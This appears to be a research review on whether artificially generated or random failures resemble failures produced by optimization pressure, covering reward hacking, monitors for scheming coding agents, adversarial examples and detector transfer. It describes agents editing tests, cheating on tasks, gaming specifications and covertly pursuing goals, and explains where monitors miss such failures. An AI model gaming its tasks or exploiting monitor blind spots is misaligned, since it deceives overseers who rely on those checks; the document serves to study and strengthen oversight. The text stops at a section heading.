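# Do Randomly Perturbed Failures Resemble Failures Produced by Optimization Pressure?

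## Three ways to find a failure, and what resemblance means

An AI system fails when it does something its designers did not want. For example, an image classifier might mislabel a picture, a walking robot might fall over, or a coding agent might edit its tests instead of fixing the program. Developers cannot remove all such failures in advance, so they often add a monitor, which scores the system's inputs or actions and flags likely failures for someone to block or review. Developers need examples of failure to build a monitor, but a good system produces very few.

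In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing. The finished controller fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testers who drew starting positions at random would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than the training itself took, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. The numbers are larger for language models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may answer safely throughout a small beta test but reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

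Developers therefore make failures artificially. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, wanted transcripts of AI research agents cheating on their tasks, but agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, and when they did, the cheating took only a few forms. So the researchers had a language model write cheating commands into honest transcripts. Their collection holds 41 natural cases and 128 manufactured ones. A monitor built from manufactured failures is useful only if they resemble the failures that occur in use. Some of those will instead come from training that rewards the system for behaving badly.

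### The failure set and three ways of drawing from it

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error set" for all the inputs that an image classifier gets wrong. Any system similarly has a failure set, which contains every input or behavior on which it does the wrong thing, however anyone finds them. A specification has to define what counts as wrong. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a failure as any violation of a specification, such as the requirement that two aircraft never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

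Random perturbation is the simplest way to draw from this set. A tester adds noise to an image, nudges a robot or alters a line of code, drawing each change from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the outcome. Failures then turn up in proportion to their probability, so common failures make up most of the sample. If p(x) is the probability of drawing a failure x, and P is the total probability of all failures, then a failure found this way is x with probability p(x)/P.

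Adversarial search uses information about what brings the system closer to failure. Corso and colleagues describe the usual device, a cost function that measures how safe a simulated run was. For collision avoidance this is often the smallest distance between the vehicles, and the search algorithm adjusts the disturbances until that distance falls below the permitted limit. The choice of cost function determines which failure comes out: the nearest, the most probable or the most damaging. The drawback, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), is that such searches tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the set unexplored. (Rare-event estimation, which oversamples dangerous cases and then corrects for having done so, needs broader coverage.)

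Optimization drift happens without anyone looking for failures. Developers train a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, on a proxy reward. This is a score that stands in for the true reward, the outcome they want. Training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gains proxy reward in a way that doesn't serve the true reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out where such training leads for a language model. Write π₀(x) for the starting model's probability of producing output x, and r(x) for the reward. If training maximizes reward and nothing else, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. In practice developers usually subtract a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the starting model.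 The best policy is then

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each output keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. An output that was very rare at the start can therefore become common, provided that its reward is high enough relative to β.

### A system with two failures

Suppose a system can fail in only two ways. Failure A occurs in 1 of every 100 random trials. Failure B occurs in 1 of every 1,000,000 and earns the highest proxy reward of anything the system can do.

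A tester who runs about a million random trials collects about 10,000 failures. On average one of them is B, and there is a 37% chance that none is.

Best-of-n sampling puts the same system under a simple form of optimization pressure. A developer draws n samples, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 3,000,000, the chance that B is among the samples is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^3,000,000, or about 95%. Nothing scores higher than B, so this is also the chance that the developer keeps it, even though B made up only about one ten-thousandth of the tester's collection. With weaker optimization, the chance falls to 9.5% at n = 100,000 and 0.1% at n = 1,000.

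Few developers would draw three million samples for one answer, but according to Korbak and colleagues' formula, training can have the same effect. If B's reward exceeds A's by 1 and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of B against A by e, about 2.7, which leaves A some 3,700 times as common as B. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and B becomes roughly twice as common as A. These are the results of perfect training. A real run may never reach them, because it can't reward B if it never produces B.

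KL divergence measures how far the optimization has moved the system's behavior. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one, averaged over the outputs that the new policy produces. It is zero when nothing has changed. Many papers calculate the figure for best-of-n as log n − (n−1)/n, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula gives only an upper bound. The bound can be loose. For a fair coin on which heads scores higher than tails, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For the two-failure system the gap is small. The formula gives 13.9 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and a tighter bound from the same paper gives 13.6. The divergence would have been the same if the top-scoring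 output had been an excellent answer instead of a failure.

### Scoring a monitor

Suppose a developer trains a monitor on the tester's 10,000 failures, which include thousands of examples of A and at most one of B. Monitors are usually judged by their AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. If this monitor scores every A above every harmless run, but scores B like an average harmless run, its AUROC on randomly found failures is 99.995%. Its AUROC on B alone is only 50%, which the developer can't tell from the overall figure.

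Forecasts can go wrong for a similar reason. Developers sometimes use test results to predict how bad the worst failures in deployment will be. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that these predictions underestimate the failures when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.

A second weakness of AUROC is that it averages over every possible alarm threshold, including those that produce too many false alarms to be usable. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that trigger an alarm. If ten of a million runs are failures, a monitor that catches all ten at a false-positive rate of 1% also gives reviewers about 10,000 false alarms to check. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) study monitors for agents that covertly pursue goals of their own. Because they expect this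 behavior to be rare, they focus on performance at false-positive rates below 20%. That limit is still generous, since a rate of 20% in the example above would produce about 200,000 false alarms.

Other researchers fix the false-positive rate beforehand and report the share of failures caught. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of coding agents that cheat, sets each monitor's threshold at a rate of 2%. One of its two benchmarks had only 187 honest runs for setting the threshold, so about four of them determine it.

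### Four meanings of "resemble"

Researchers who ask whether two kinds of failure are alike may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Two failures can lie in the same region of the failure set. Ford and colleagues drew flat slices through the space of possible images and found an error from random noise and an error from a deliberate attack in one connected region. The attack's error was far closer to the original image, though, and even a nearby error can be very hard to hit by chance. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, tried as many as 700,000 random perturbations per image, each the same size as the attack's. Except at large sizes, the random perturbations caused far fewer misclassifications than the attacks did.

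Two failures can also have the same cause but look quite different. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) describes a detector for faults in the data from ATLAS, a particle-physics experiment at CERN. The detector was trained on artificial faults and tested on types left out of training, with the false-positive rate held to 1%. When all the training faults came from a catalogue of specific patterns, it caught 17.9% of the unseen types. When half came from generic families based on broad mechanisms, such as a local fault or a shifted energy scale, it caught 33.8%. The paper notes that the unseen types were new patterns, not new mechanisms. A shared cause therefore helped, but the detector still missed about two thirds of the faults.

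A third meaning of resemblance is that the same tests expose both kinds of failure. Uesato and colleagues replayed the starting positions from which their humanoid had fallen during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but for one of the trained controllers, none of the old positions produced a fall. A controller can learn to handle the situations where it once failed and still fail in others.

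The fourth meaning, that the same monitor catches both kinds of failure, is the one that matters for oversight. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to spot safety and permission violations in coding tasks. The share of these violations it missed fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate rose to 86% on specification gaming, where an agent follows the literal instructions of a task but defeats its purpose.

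The first kind of resemblance does not guarantee the last, because a monitor that recognizes some failures in a region may not recognize the rest. Suppose a crane fails under any load above 2 tonnes. Random loads almost never exceed 3 tonnes, so every failure in the training data lies between 2 and 3, and a monitor that flags only that range makes no mistakes on the training data. A policy rewarded for moving heavy loads then lifts 8 tonnes. This failure has the same cause as the others and lies in the same unbroken region, but the monitor misses it. *AutoMonitor-Bench* has no comparable geometry, but *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* offers a similar explanation for its detector's trouble with very large deviations. In training, deviations of that size occurred only in harmless anomalies, and the detector uses decision trees, which do not extrapolate beyond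 the range of their training data.

The inference fails in the other direction too, since a monitor can sometimes catch real failures that lie far from its training examples. In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) painted noise-shaped blemishes onto photographs of sound factory containers. Inside an image-recognition network, they compared the average shift from a sound container to a painted defect with the shift from a sound container to a real one. An angle of 0° between the shifts would mean the same change, and 90° an unrelated one. The angle was 73°, compared with 23° between two halves of the real defects. A classifier trained with the painted defects as its examples of damage reached an AUROC of only 70% on real damage, and adding a tenth of the available real defects raised this to 88%.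 Yet three other methods, which trained on sound containers and used noise-made defects only as a training signal, reached 87% to 90% without any real defects. Wahyudi and colleagues suggest that, for these methods, an artificial defect may only have to differ from a sound container.

How much realism a monitor needs thus depends partly on how it works. *Noise & pattern* (2025) argues that artificial corruptions are enough for training when they capture the essential aspects of real defects, and recommends varying their shape, texture and opacity. Some of Wahyudi and colleagues' results fit this view. On a standard benchmark's images of surface textures, where the angle was 42°, their classifier did as well with artificial defects alone (99.5%) as with a tenth of the real ones (99.4%). On the benchmark's photographs of objects, where the angle was 65°, it scored 87% with artificial defects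 alone. Performance fell as the angle grew, but three groups of images are too few to establish a rule.

Evidence from language-model agents is also encouraging. Storf and colleagues selected monitors using only 2,000 synthetic transcripts, and these monitors had some success detecting misbehavior in 7,500 runs where agents executed actual code. But those agents misbehaved because the researchers had given them a secret malicious task. The monitors transferred from one kind of staged misbehavior to a more realistic kind, and neither came from a policy that training had rewarded for misbehaving.

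## Image classifiers: random noise and adversarial perturbations

Researchers can measure random noise and deliberately searched-for harmful changes to a picture on the same scale, by how far the altered picture lies from the original. An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each color channel of each pixel, so each picture is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. Pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, have 3,072 dimensions. Those from ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, usually have 150,528.

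When a search finds a small change that makes the classifier err, researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. People often can't see the change. Most searches follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel value up or down by the same amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns the picture to the permitted range whenever a step moves it outside.

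In 2019, Ford and colleagues argued that noise errors and adversarial examples are two signs of the same underlying problem. In 2026, Rossolini published measurements suggesting that a strong attack's success is a poor predictor of how a classifier behaves in noise. The same geometry explains most of both results, although they seem to conflict.

### How near the closest error must be

Suppose that a classifier's decision boundary, the surface that separates one answer from another, is flat. Take a picture that the classifier gets right and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its numbers. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the answer. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the picture has. It must exceed the distance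 to the boundary with probability μ, so

distance to the nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Ford and colleagues give an example with an error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise vector typically has length σ√d, where d is the number of dimensions. In three dimensions that is about 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 it is about 5.54, which is 24 times that distance. In that case, almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the answer, while an attacker can move straight toward the boundary and reach an error with a perturbation of about 0.23.

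Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several of them. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell close to the flat-boundary prediction. The largest departures came from a network trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training), whose errors were farther away than the formula predicted. These distances are estimates, since PGD can miss a nearer error.

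### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality supports part of this argument without assuming a flat boundary. In the classical version, the circle has the shortest perimeter of all plane shapes with a given area. The Gaussian version measures sets by probability instead of area. Among all sets that Gaussian noise hits with probability μ, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when expanded to include all points within a fixed distance of it.

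Noisy pictures are therefore farthest from errors when the errors form a half-space. If μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy picture to its nearest error can't exceed −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), whatever shape the errors form. More generally, the share of noisy pictures that have an error within distance t is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ). In the example above, at least half of the noisy pictures have an error within 0.23, and at least 95% have one within 0.4. Ford and colleagues measured these distances for five networks and found them close to the maximum, so the distances could hardly increase unless the networks also made fewer errors in noise.

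The theorem is about noisy pictures, but the usual worry is about clean ones. It allows for a classifier that errs only when the noise is longer than 5.71. With σ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, this classifier would err on about 1% of noisy pictures but have no errors near the clean one. The claim that clean pictures have nearby errors rests on the measurements, which found boundaries that behave as if they were nearly flat.

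More recently, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applied the isoperimetric approach to networks with random weights.

### What the slices add

In one of the slices mentioned earlier, which runs through an ImageNet picture of a panda, a noise error and an attack error lie in the same connected region. At σ = 0.08, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is about 0.25 from the original picture, and PGD found one at 0.19. The noise errors were about 31 away. Within the slice, the poodle region has a nearly straight edge.

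The same panda also shows a limit of the formula. When Ford and colleagues searched for any wrong class, they found an error at a distance of 0.024, where the network classified the image as "indri", a kind of lemur. That is ten times closer than the distance the formula predicts for poodles. An error rate in noise predicts the distance to the kinds of error that noise produces, but a rarer kind may be closer. In another of their slices, the noise error and the attack error belonged to different classes.

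For one CIFAR-10 picture, the researchers collected many errors from noise at σ = 0.05, each typically about 2.8 from the original, and averaged them. Averaging cancels most of the differences between the errors and keeps what they have in common. The network still misclassified the average, which was only 0.33 from the original. PGD's closest error was at 0.12, and the flat-boundary formula gives 0.11 for this picture's error rate of 1.7%. The noise errors therefore shared a component that was nearly enough by itself to change the answer. This is direct evidence, though from only one picture, that random failures can contain information about a failure that random testing would never reach.

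### Between pure noise and full search

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out what happens between random noise and adversarial perturbations. They pick m random directions and let an attacker search only combinations of them. With m = 1 the attacker is limited to one random line, and with m = d the search is unrestricted.

For a flat boundary, the result follows from the fact that an arrow of length 1 pointing straight at the boundary has a projection of length about √(m/d) onto m random directions. An attacker confined to those directions moves toward the boundary at only that rate, so must go about √(d/m) times as far as an unrestricted one. On ImageNet, some 1,500 random directions are 1% of d, so a search over them finds an error at about √100, or 10, times the minimum distance. A single random direction typically needs a change nearly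 400 times the minimum.

The law extends to curved boundaries if they bend gently enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure bending at each point by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits on either side of it. The smallest such radius must be at least roughly 5d/m times the distance to the nearest error, or 500 times that distance for m = 0.01d. The requirement becomes stricter as m shrinks, because a more restricted attacker travels farther and the boundary can bend more over that distance. When the condition holds and m is large, the restricted search's distance is, with high probability, between about 0.9 and 1.5 times the law's prediction.

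In tests on four networks, with 1,000 pictures each, the average distance was within about 10% of the law's prediction, even when the search was limited to one hundredth of the dimensions. Two-dimensional cross-sections looked nearly flat, though the researchers did not measure the curvature directly, which is difficult in so many dimensions. They also tried directions that were not fully random, building a perturbation entirely from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. The change to the picture was imperceptible but still produced a wrong answer.

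With a little search, a perturbation that is random in 99% of its dimensions can therefore cause errors that pure noise of the same size almost never would.

### How seldom noise finds what an attack finds

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put a number on "almost never". Let ε be the distance from a picture to a flat boundary, and draw random perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the picture. The probability that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

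½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2).

For CIFAR-10 and perturbations ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the bound is about 1 in 10 million. It shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

The experiments show a similar but smaller gap. Sutton and colleagues trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and attacked each picture along a single gradient direction. For the median network, the attack worked on 90% of correctly classified test pictures. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each picture on which the attack had worked, and counted the picture as vulnerable if any of them changed the network's answer. Of these pictures, 0.17% were vulnerable to noise up to twice as long as the attack, 2.6% at five times the length, and 41% at ten times. For ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the attack worked on 94% of pictures, but only 2.5% of those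 were vulnerable to noise ten times as long.

The 41% figure is far higher than the theory predicts. If the boundary were flat and the attack had found the shortest way to it, 2,000 random perturbations at ten times the attack's length would cause an error on only about 1 picture in 5,000. One likely reason for the gap is that the attack tried only one direction, so its length overstates the distance to the boundary. For a picture of a cat, the attack needed a change of length 1.94. Noise of length 19.4 fooled the network 83 times out of 2,000, and at that rate Ford and colleagues' formula puts the nearest error only about 0.6 away. If that estimate is roughly right, the noise test gave evidence of a nearby error that the weak attack missed and a better search might have found. But the boundary could also be curved, in which case the formula doesn't apply.

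Sutton and colleagues also describe a model in which noise testing would work because the two classes touch. As the number of dimensions grows, typical pictures get closer to the boundary, and noise of a fixed size keeps a fair chance of pushing them across it. If there is a gap of fixed width between the classes, that chance falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. Developers normally want a gap because it protects against ordinary disturbances, but it also makes noise testing a poor way to discover that attacks will succeed.

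### How much an attack must resemble noise

An attack and a noise vector of the same size can point in completely different directions. Rossolini studies perturbations between these two directions with a measure called directional perturbation risk. Rossolini first records the direction of an attack on a picture, whether or not the attack succeeded, then draws Gaussian noise whose average is shifted by an amount κ in that direction, rescales the result to the size of the attack and adds it to the picture. The risk is the share of 256 such perturbations that make the classifier err. At κ = 0 the perturbations are pure noise, and as κ grows they converge on the attack.

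Rossolini's reference point is κ* = d^(1/4), a little under 20 for ImageNet. This shift is small compared with the length of the noise vector, which is about 388 before rescaling. At κ*, the angle between a perturbation and the attack is about 87°, compared with about 90° for pure noise.

The table gives Rossolini's results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The pixel limit allows each pixel value to change by at most 4/255 of its full range. The length limit caps the perturbation's total length at 1.0. Rossolini's own noise-aware attack averages the gradient over ten noisy copies of the picture at every step, which steers it toward directions where neighboring perturbations also work.

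| Attack | Success, pixel limit | Risk at κ*, pixel limit | Success, length limit | Risk at κ*, length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 0.015 | 99.9% | 0.053 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 0.026 | 96.6% | 0.056 |
| FGSM with momentum, 10 steps | 99.9% | 0.079 | 97.9% | 0.113 |
| FGSM | 92.9% | 0.094 | 80.1% | 0.117 |
| Noise-aware attack | 99.0% | 0.106 | 95.7% | 0.128 |

Under the pixel limit, PGD with 20 steps fooled the network on every picture, but only 1.5% of the perturbations biased toward its direction did so. FGSM, which specialists consider a weak attack, succeeded less often, but perturbations biased toward its direction fooled the network six times as often as those biased toward PGD's. A tester who wants to know how a classifier will cope with disturbances may therefore learn more from FGSM than from PGD. More successful attacks do not always resemble noise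 less, however. FGSM with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, succeeded almost as often as PGD, and perturbations biased toward its direction fooled the network five times as often as those biased toward PGD's.

Part of the gap under the pixel limit may come from how the sizes are matched. According to the paper's appendix, noise is scaled to the right size by dividing it by its own size. Under a pixel limit, only the largest change in the noise then reaches 4/255 and most of the others are much smaller, while FGSM changes every number by the full amount. The noise therefore has less than a quarter of the attack's length. The length limit avoids this problem, and under it PGD's risk rises to 0.053, still less than half that of the noise-aware attack.

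Real noise is even less dangerous than these low risks suggest. Before rescaling, the component of pure noise in any given direction has a standard deviation of 1. A shift of κ* moves that component by almost 20 standard deviations, which pure noise would never do in practice. So κ* is close to noise in overall angle, but not in the direction that matters. Rossolini presents κ* only as a convenient reference, and reports that the pictures most at risk near κ* still tend to be most at risk from pure noise, though this agreement weakens quickly at higher values of κ.

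### One region, two ways of sampling it

In Rossolini's test, which used up to 700,000 random perturbations per picture, a picture counted as misclassified if any one of them produced a wrong answer. Noise still caused far fewer misclassifications than the attacks, except when the perturbations were large.

Ford and colleagues' formula predicts this result. Noise crosses a flat boundary once in 700,000 tries when the boundary is about 4.7 standard deviations away. The total length of that noise is about 83 times the distance to the boundary in 150,528 dimensions, and 12 times in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. An attack needs to be only as long as the distance to the boundary. Between those two sizes, the attack succeeds and the noise test finds nothing, although both probe the same region beyond the same boundary. Once the permitted size is large enough, noise crosses too, and the two error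 rates converge.

A slice can show that two errors belong to one connected region, but not how likely noise is to land near either of them, which the sampling experiments measure. In the panda example, noise reaches the poodle region, but only far from the original image.

A flat boundary doesn't explain everything. If the perturbations and the attack had equal lengths, and the attack pointed straight at a flat boundary a tenth of its length away, a quarter of the perturbations would fail at a κ of about 38. Rossolini measured 39 for FGSM on ResNet-50 and 68 for PGD with 20 steps. These are averages over pictures with different boundaries, so the match for FGSM could be partly luck, but PGD evidently ends up in places where fewer of the neighboring perturbations also fail. The errors that a strong search finds are rarer than noise errors and, to some extent, more specialized.

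### Whether a cure for one helps the other

If noise errors and attack errors come from the same source, training against one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found that it often does. Adversarial training made their CIFAR-10 network more tolerant of noise, and training on noisy pictures moderately improved its resistance to attacks. A simple noise test can also reveal defenses that don't work. Several published defenses had seemed to work only because they disrupted the gradients that attackers follow, and none of them reduced errors in noise.

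Adversarial training sometimes lowered accuracy on corrupted images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network was 78% accurate under Gaussian noise, compared with 97% for an ordinary network, and 28% accurate under noise that blackens random pixels, compared with 81%. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to round each pixel toward black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast changes from 86% to 55%. Resistance to one kind of disturbance is therefore weak evidence of resistance to kinds that differ from it in more than size.

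Noise training helped less in Sutton and colleagues' experiments than in Ford and colleagues'. It barely changed the share of pictures that Sutton and colleagues could attack, and heavy noise reduced accuracy considerably. Some of the disagreement comes from how they measured success. They called a picture attackable if any change up to length 5 worked, a limit so large that most pictures are attackable with or without noise training. A modest increase in the distance to the nearest error would hardly affect that count.

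Classifiers newer than those in the 2016 and 2019 papers make fewer random errors. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on random color changes, masks and other corruptions that don't use gradients. The failure rate was about 3 percentage points lower with a tenfold increase in training data, and about 13 points lower with a tenfold increase in model size. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures overlaid with geometric masks learned to cope with masks of new shapes, but not with masks in new colors.

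Zimmerli and colleagues ran no gradient attacks, so their results don't show whether the nearest errors have also moved farther away. The flat-boundary formula suggests that they would not move far. If the error rate in noise falls a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, the distance to the nearest error grows by only 60%, from 2.3σ to 3.7σ. Rossolini's tests suggest that the gap between noise and attack persists in newer networks. They included the vision transformer ViT-B, which PGD with 20 steps fooled on 99.7% of pictures under the pixel limit, with a risk at κ* of 0.009.

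Researchers still disagree about why errors lie so close. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the region of pictures that a network confidently assigns to one class. They start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is more than 90% confident of, say, "cat". For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these pictures vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in about 10 by the same measure. A region that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to every picture, so a small change can move a picture into it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better.

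The explanation may be partly circular. Each search starts from a different random picture, so if a small change is enough to make the network confident, the end points will be almost as spread out as the starting points. High dimension is then another sign of the vulnerability as well as a possible cause. Because Salvatore and colleagues reached these regions by search, their result shows which errors exist but doesn't measure how often noise would produce them.

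### Confidence as a warning sign

A classifier gives each answer a probability, called its confidence. The simplest monitor that doesn't require training a separate detector on perturbed pictures flags answers with low confidence.

Rossolini examined whether the network's confidence on the clean picture indicates which pictures are at risk. With the noise-aware attack at κ = 5, the pictures with a risk close to 1 were mostly those the network had been unsure about, while those it had classified confidently had a risk close to zero. At κ = 20, high risk extended to pictures with higher confidence, more so for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B, and from κ = 50 it extended to many of those with the highest confidence. Rossolini presents these results as plots, without an AUROC or a false-positive rate, so it is hard to say how well a monitor based on confidence would work.

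Rossolini cites earlier studies that found confidence unreliable for full-strength attacks. The success rates in the table are consistent with this: PGD with 20 steps fooled ResNet-50 on every picture, regardless of confidence, so no score could separate vulnerable pictures from safe ones. The flat-boundary model could explain the difference from random noise. If confidence rises with distance from the boundary, low confidence marks the pictures that noise can push across, but a strong attack can push almost any picture across.

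A monitor can also check the network's confidence on the altered picture. In the CIFAR-10 example from Ford and colleagues, the network was 99.9995% confident about the original. On the closest error PGD found, it was only 61% confident in its wrong answer, so a monitor that flags everything below 90% would have caught it. But when the researchers moved the picture another 0.07 in the same direction, the network's confidence in the wrong answer rose to 99%.

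If confidence depended only on the distance moved in the attack's direction, fewer than 1 in 200 of this picture's noise errors would reach the 99% level. A developer who tested the 90% threshold only on noise errors would probably find that it caught nearly all of them. But an attacker could get past the threshold with a total change of 0.19, about a fifteenth of the length of the noise.

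## Image detectors trained on one kind of perturbation and tested on another

A confidence threshold misses attacks that produce confident wrong answers, so researchers have also trained separate networks, called detectors, to recognize altered images. Because they choose which alterations to train and test on, their experiments directly measure how well a detector trained on one kind of alteration recognizes another.

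Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, built an early detector of this kind. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, froze it, and made an attacked copy of every training picture. The detector is a small network that branches off from one of the classifier's inner layers. It takes that layer's features as input and estimates the probability that the picture was attacked. The researchers trained it on the original pictures, labeled 0, and the attacked copies, labeled 1.

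Half of the test pictures were clean and half were attacked, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Detectors trained and tested on the same attack were more than 80% accurate for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate for attacks that pushed it below 10%. People could not see the changes in any of these pictures.

### Transfer between attacks

Metzen and colleagues also tested each detector on attacks it was not trained on. The table gives the detectors' accuracy on pictures from ten ImageNet classes. The iterative attacks closely resemble PGD. DeepFool treats the nearby decision boundaries as flat, moves toward the closest one and repeats, which tends to produce small changes. "Pixel" and "length" show how the size of an attack's change is measured, as in Rossolini's tests.

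| Trained on | FGSM | Iterative, pixel | Iterative, length | DeepFool, pixel | DeepFool, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 66% | 80% | 61% |
| Iterative, pixel | 88% | 87% | 74% | 83% | 66% |
| Iterative, length | 63% | 61% | 90% | 69% | 78% |
| DeepFool, pixel | 89% | 89% | 87% | 91% | 81% |
| DeepFool, length | 84% | 81% | 88% | 83% | 85% |

Transfer was uneven and often worked in only one direction. The detector trained on FGSM was barely better than guessing on the length version of DeepFool, but one trained on DeepFool scored 84% on FGSM. With only 500 clean pictures in the test set, gaps of two or three points mean little, but these gaps are much larger.

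DeepFool looks like the best source of training examples on this dataset. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly, while those trained on the iterative attacks did fairly well on DeepFool. A developer who had tried only one dataset would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

A detector trained on small changes usually recognized larger ones from the same attack, but a detector trained on large changes often missed small ones. This is the reverse of the crane example, where the monitor was trained only on mild overloads and missed an extreme one. Presumably, large changes leave coarse marks that the detector learns to rely on, and smaller changes don't leave them. The one exception was on ImageNet, where the detector trained on the smallest changes from the length-limited iterative attack never did better than chance, while a detector trained on changes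 three times as large recognized the small ones with 78% accuracy. Metzen and colleagues blame the training procedure, which may get stuck when the pattern is too subtle.

Later comparisons found similar gaps. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports results for LNG, a 2021 detector that compares an image with its neighbors in a reference collection. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC for PGD was 91% when training had included that attack and 63% when it had not. For AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, it fell from 84% to 58%. For FGSM it fell only from 99.9% to 98.5%, so a developer who tested transfer only on FGSM would have missed the problem.

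The newest detectors transfer better. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector built on models that score how well a picture matches a written description. The detector uses 43 numbers to summarize how well a picture matches 70 general descriptions and how that match changes when the picture is slightly shifted or blurred. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained it on PGD alone and tested it on four other attacks, with three picture collections and three networks. Its AUROC ranged from 90% to 99.8%. One of the hardest attacks warps the picture instead of adding a pattern to it. The detector scored 90% to 97% on it, while detectors trained on that attack scored at least 99%.

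*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports that a detector trained on two gradient attacks was 93.5% to 97.5% accurate on four others, while one of the older methods in the comparison stayed at about 49%. The new detector was 87% to 95% accurate when the test images came from attacks on a different classifier.

Such figures measure transfer only if the test attacks are absent from training. *NeuroTrace* (2026) states this distinction. It also trains one detector on a mixture of attacks and tests it on each of them, but does not call the result "attack-agnostic". *FeatureLens* (2025) likewise keeps training and test attacks separate, in 16 pairings.

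Yun and colleagues avoid the issue by fitting their detector to clean pictures only. It checks whether the classifier's earlier features agree with its final ones, and whether the answer stays stable when the picture changes slightly. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 99.99% for AutoAttack and 96% for Square, an attack that uses random search instead of gradients. The detector did worse in another test, where it caught 89% of AutoAttack's pictures at a false-positive rate of 5%, and only 94% at a rate of 50%. Those two results allow an AUROC of at most about 97%, so they can't come from the same run as the 99.99%.

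### Detecting a perturbation and detecting a failure

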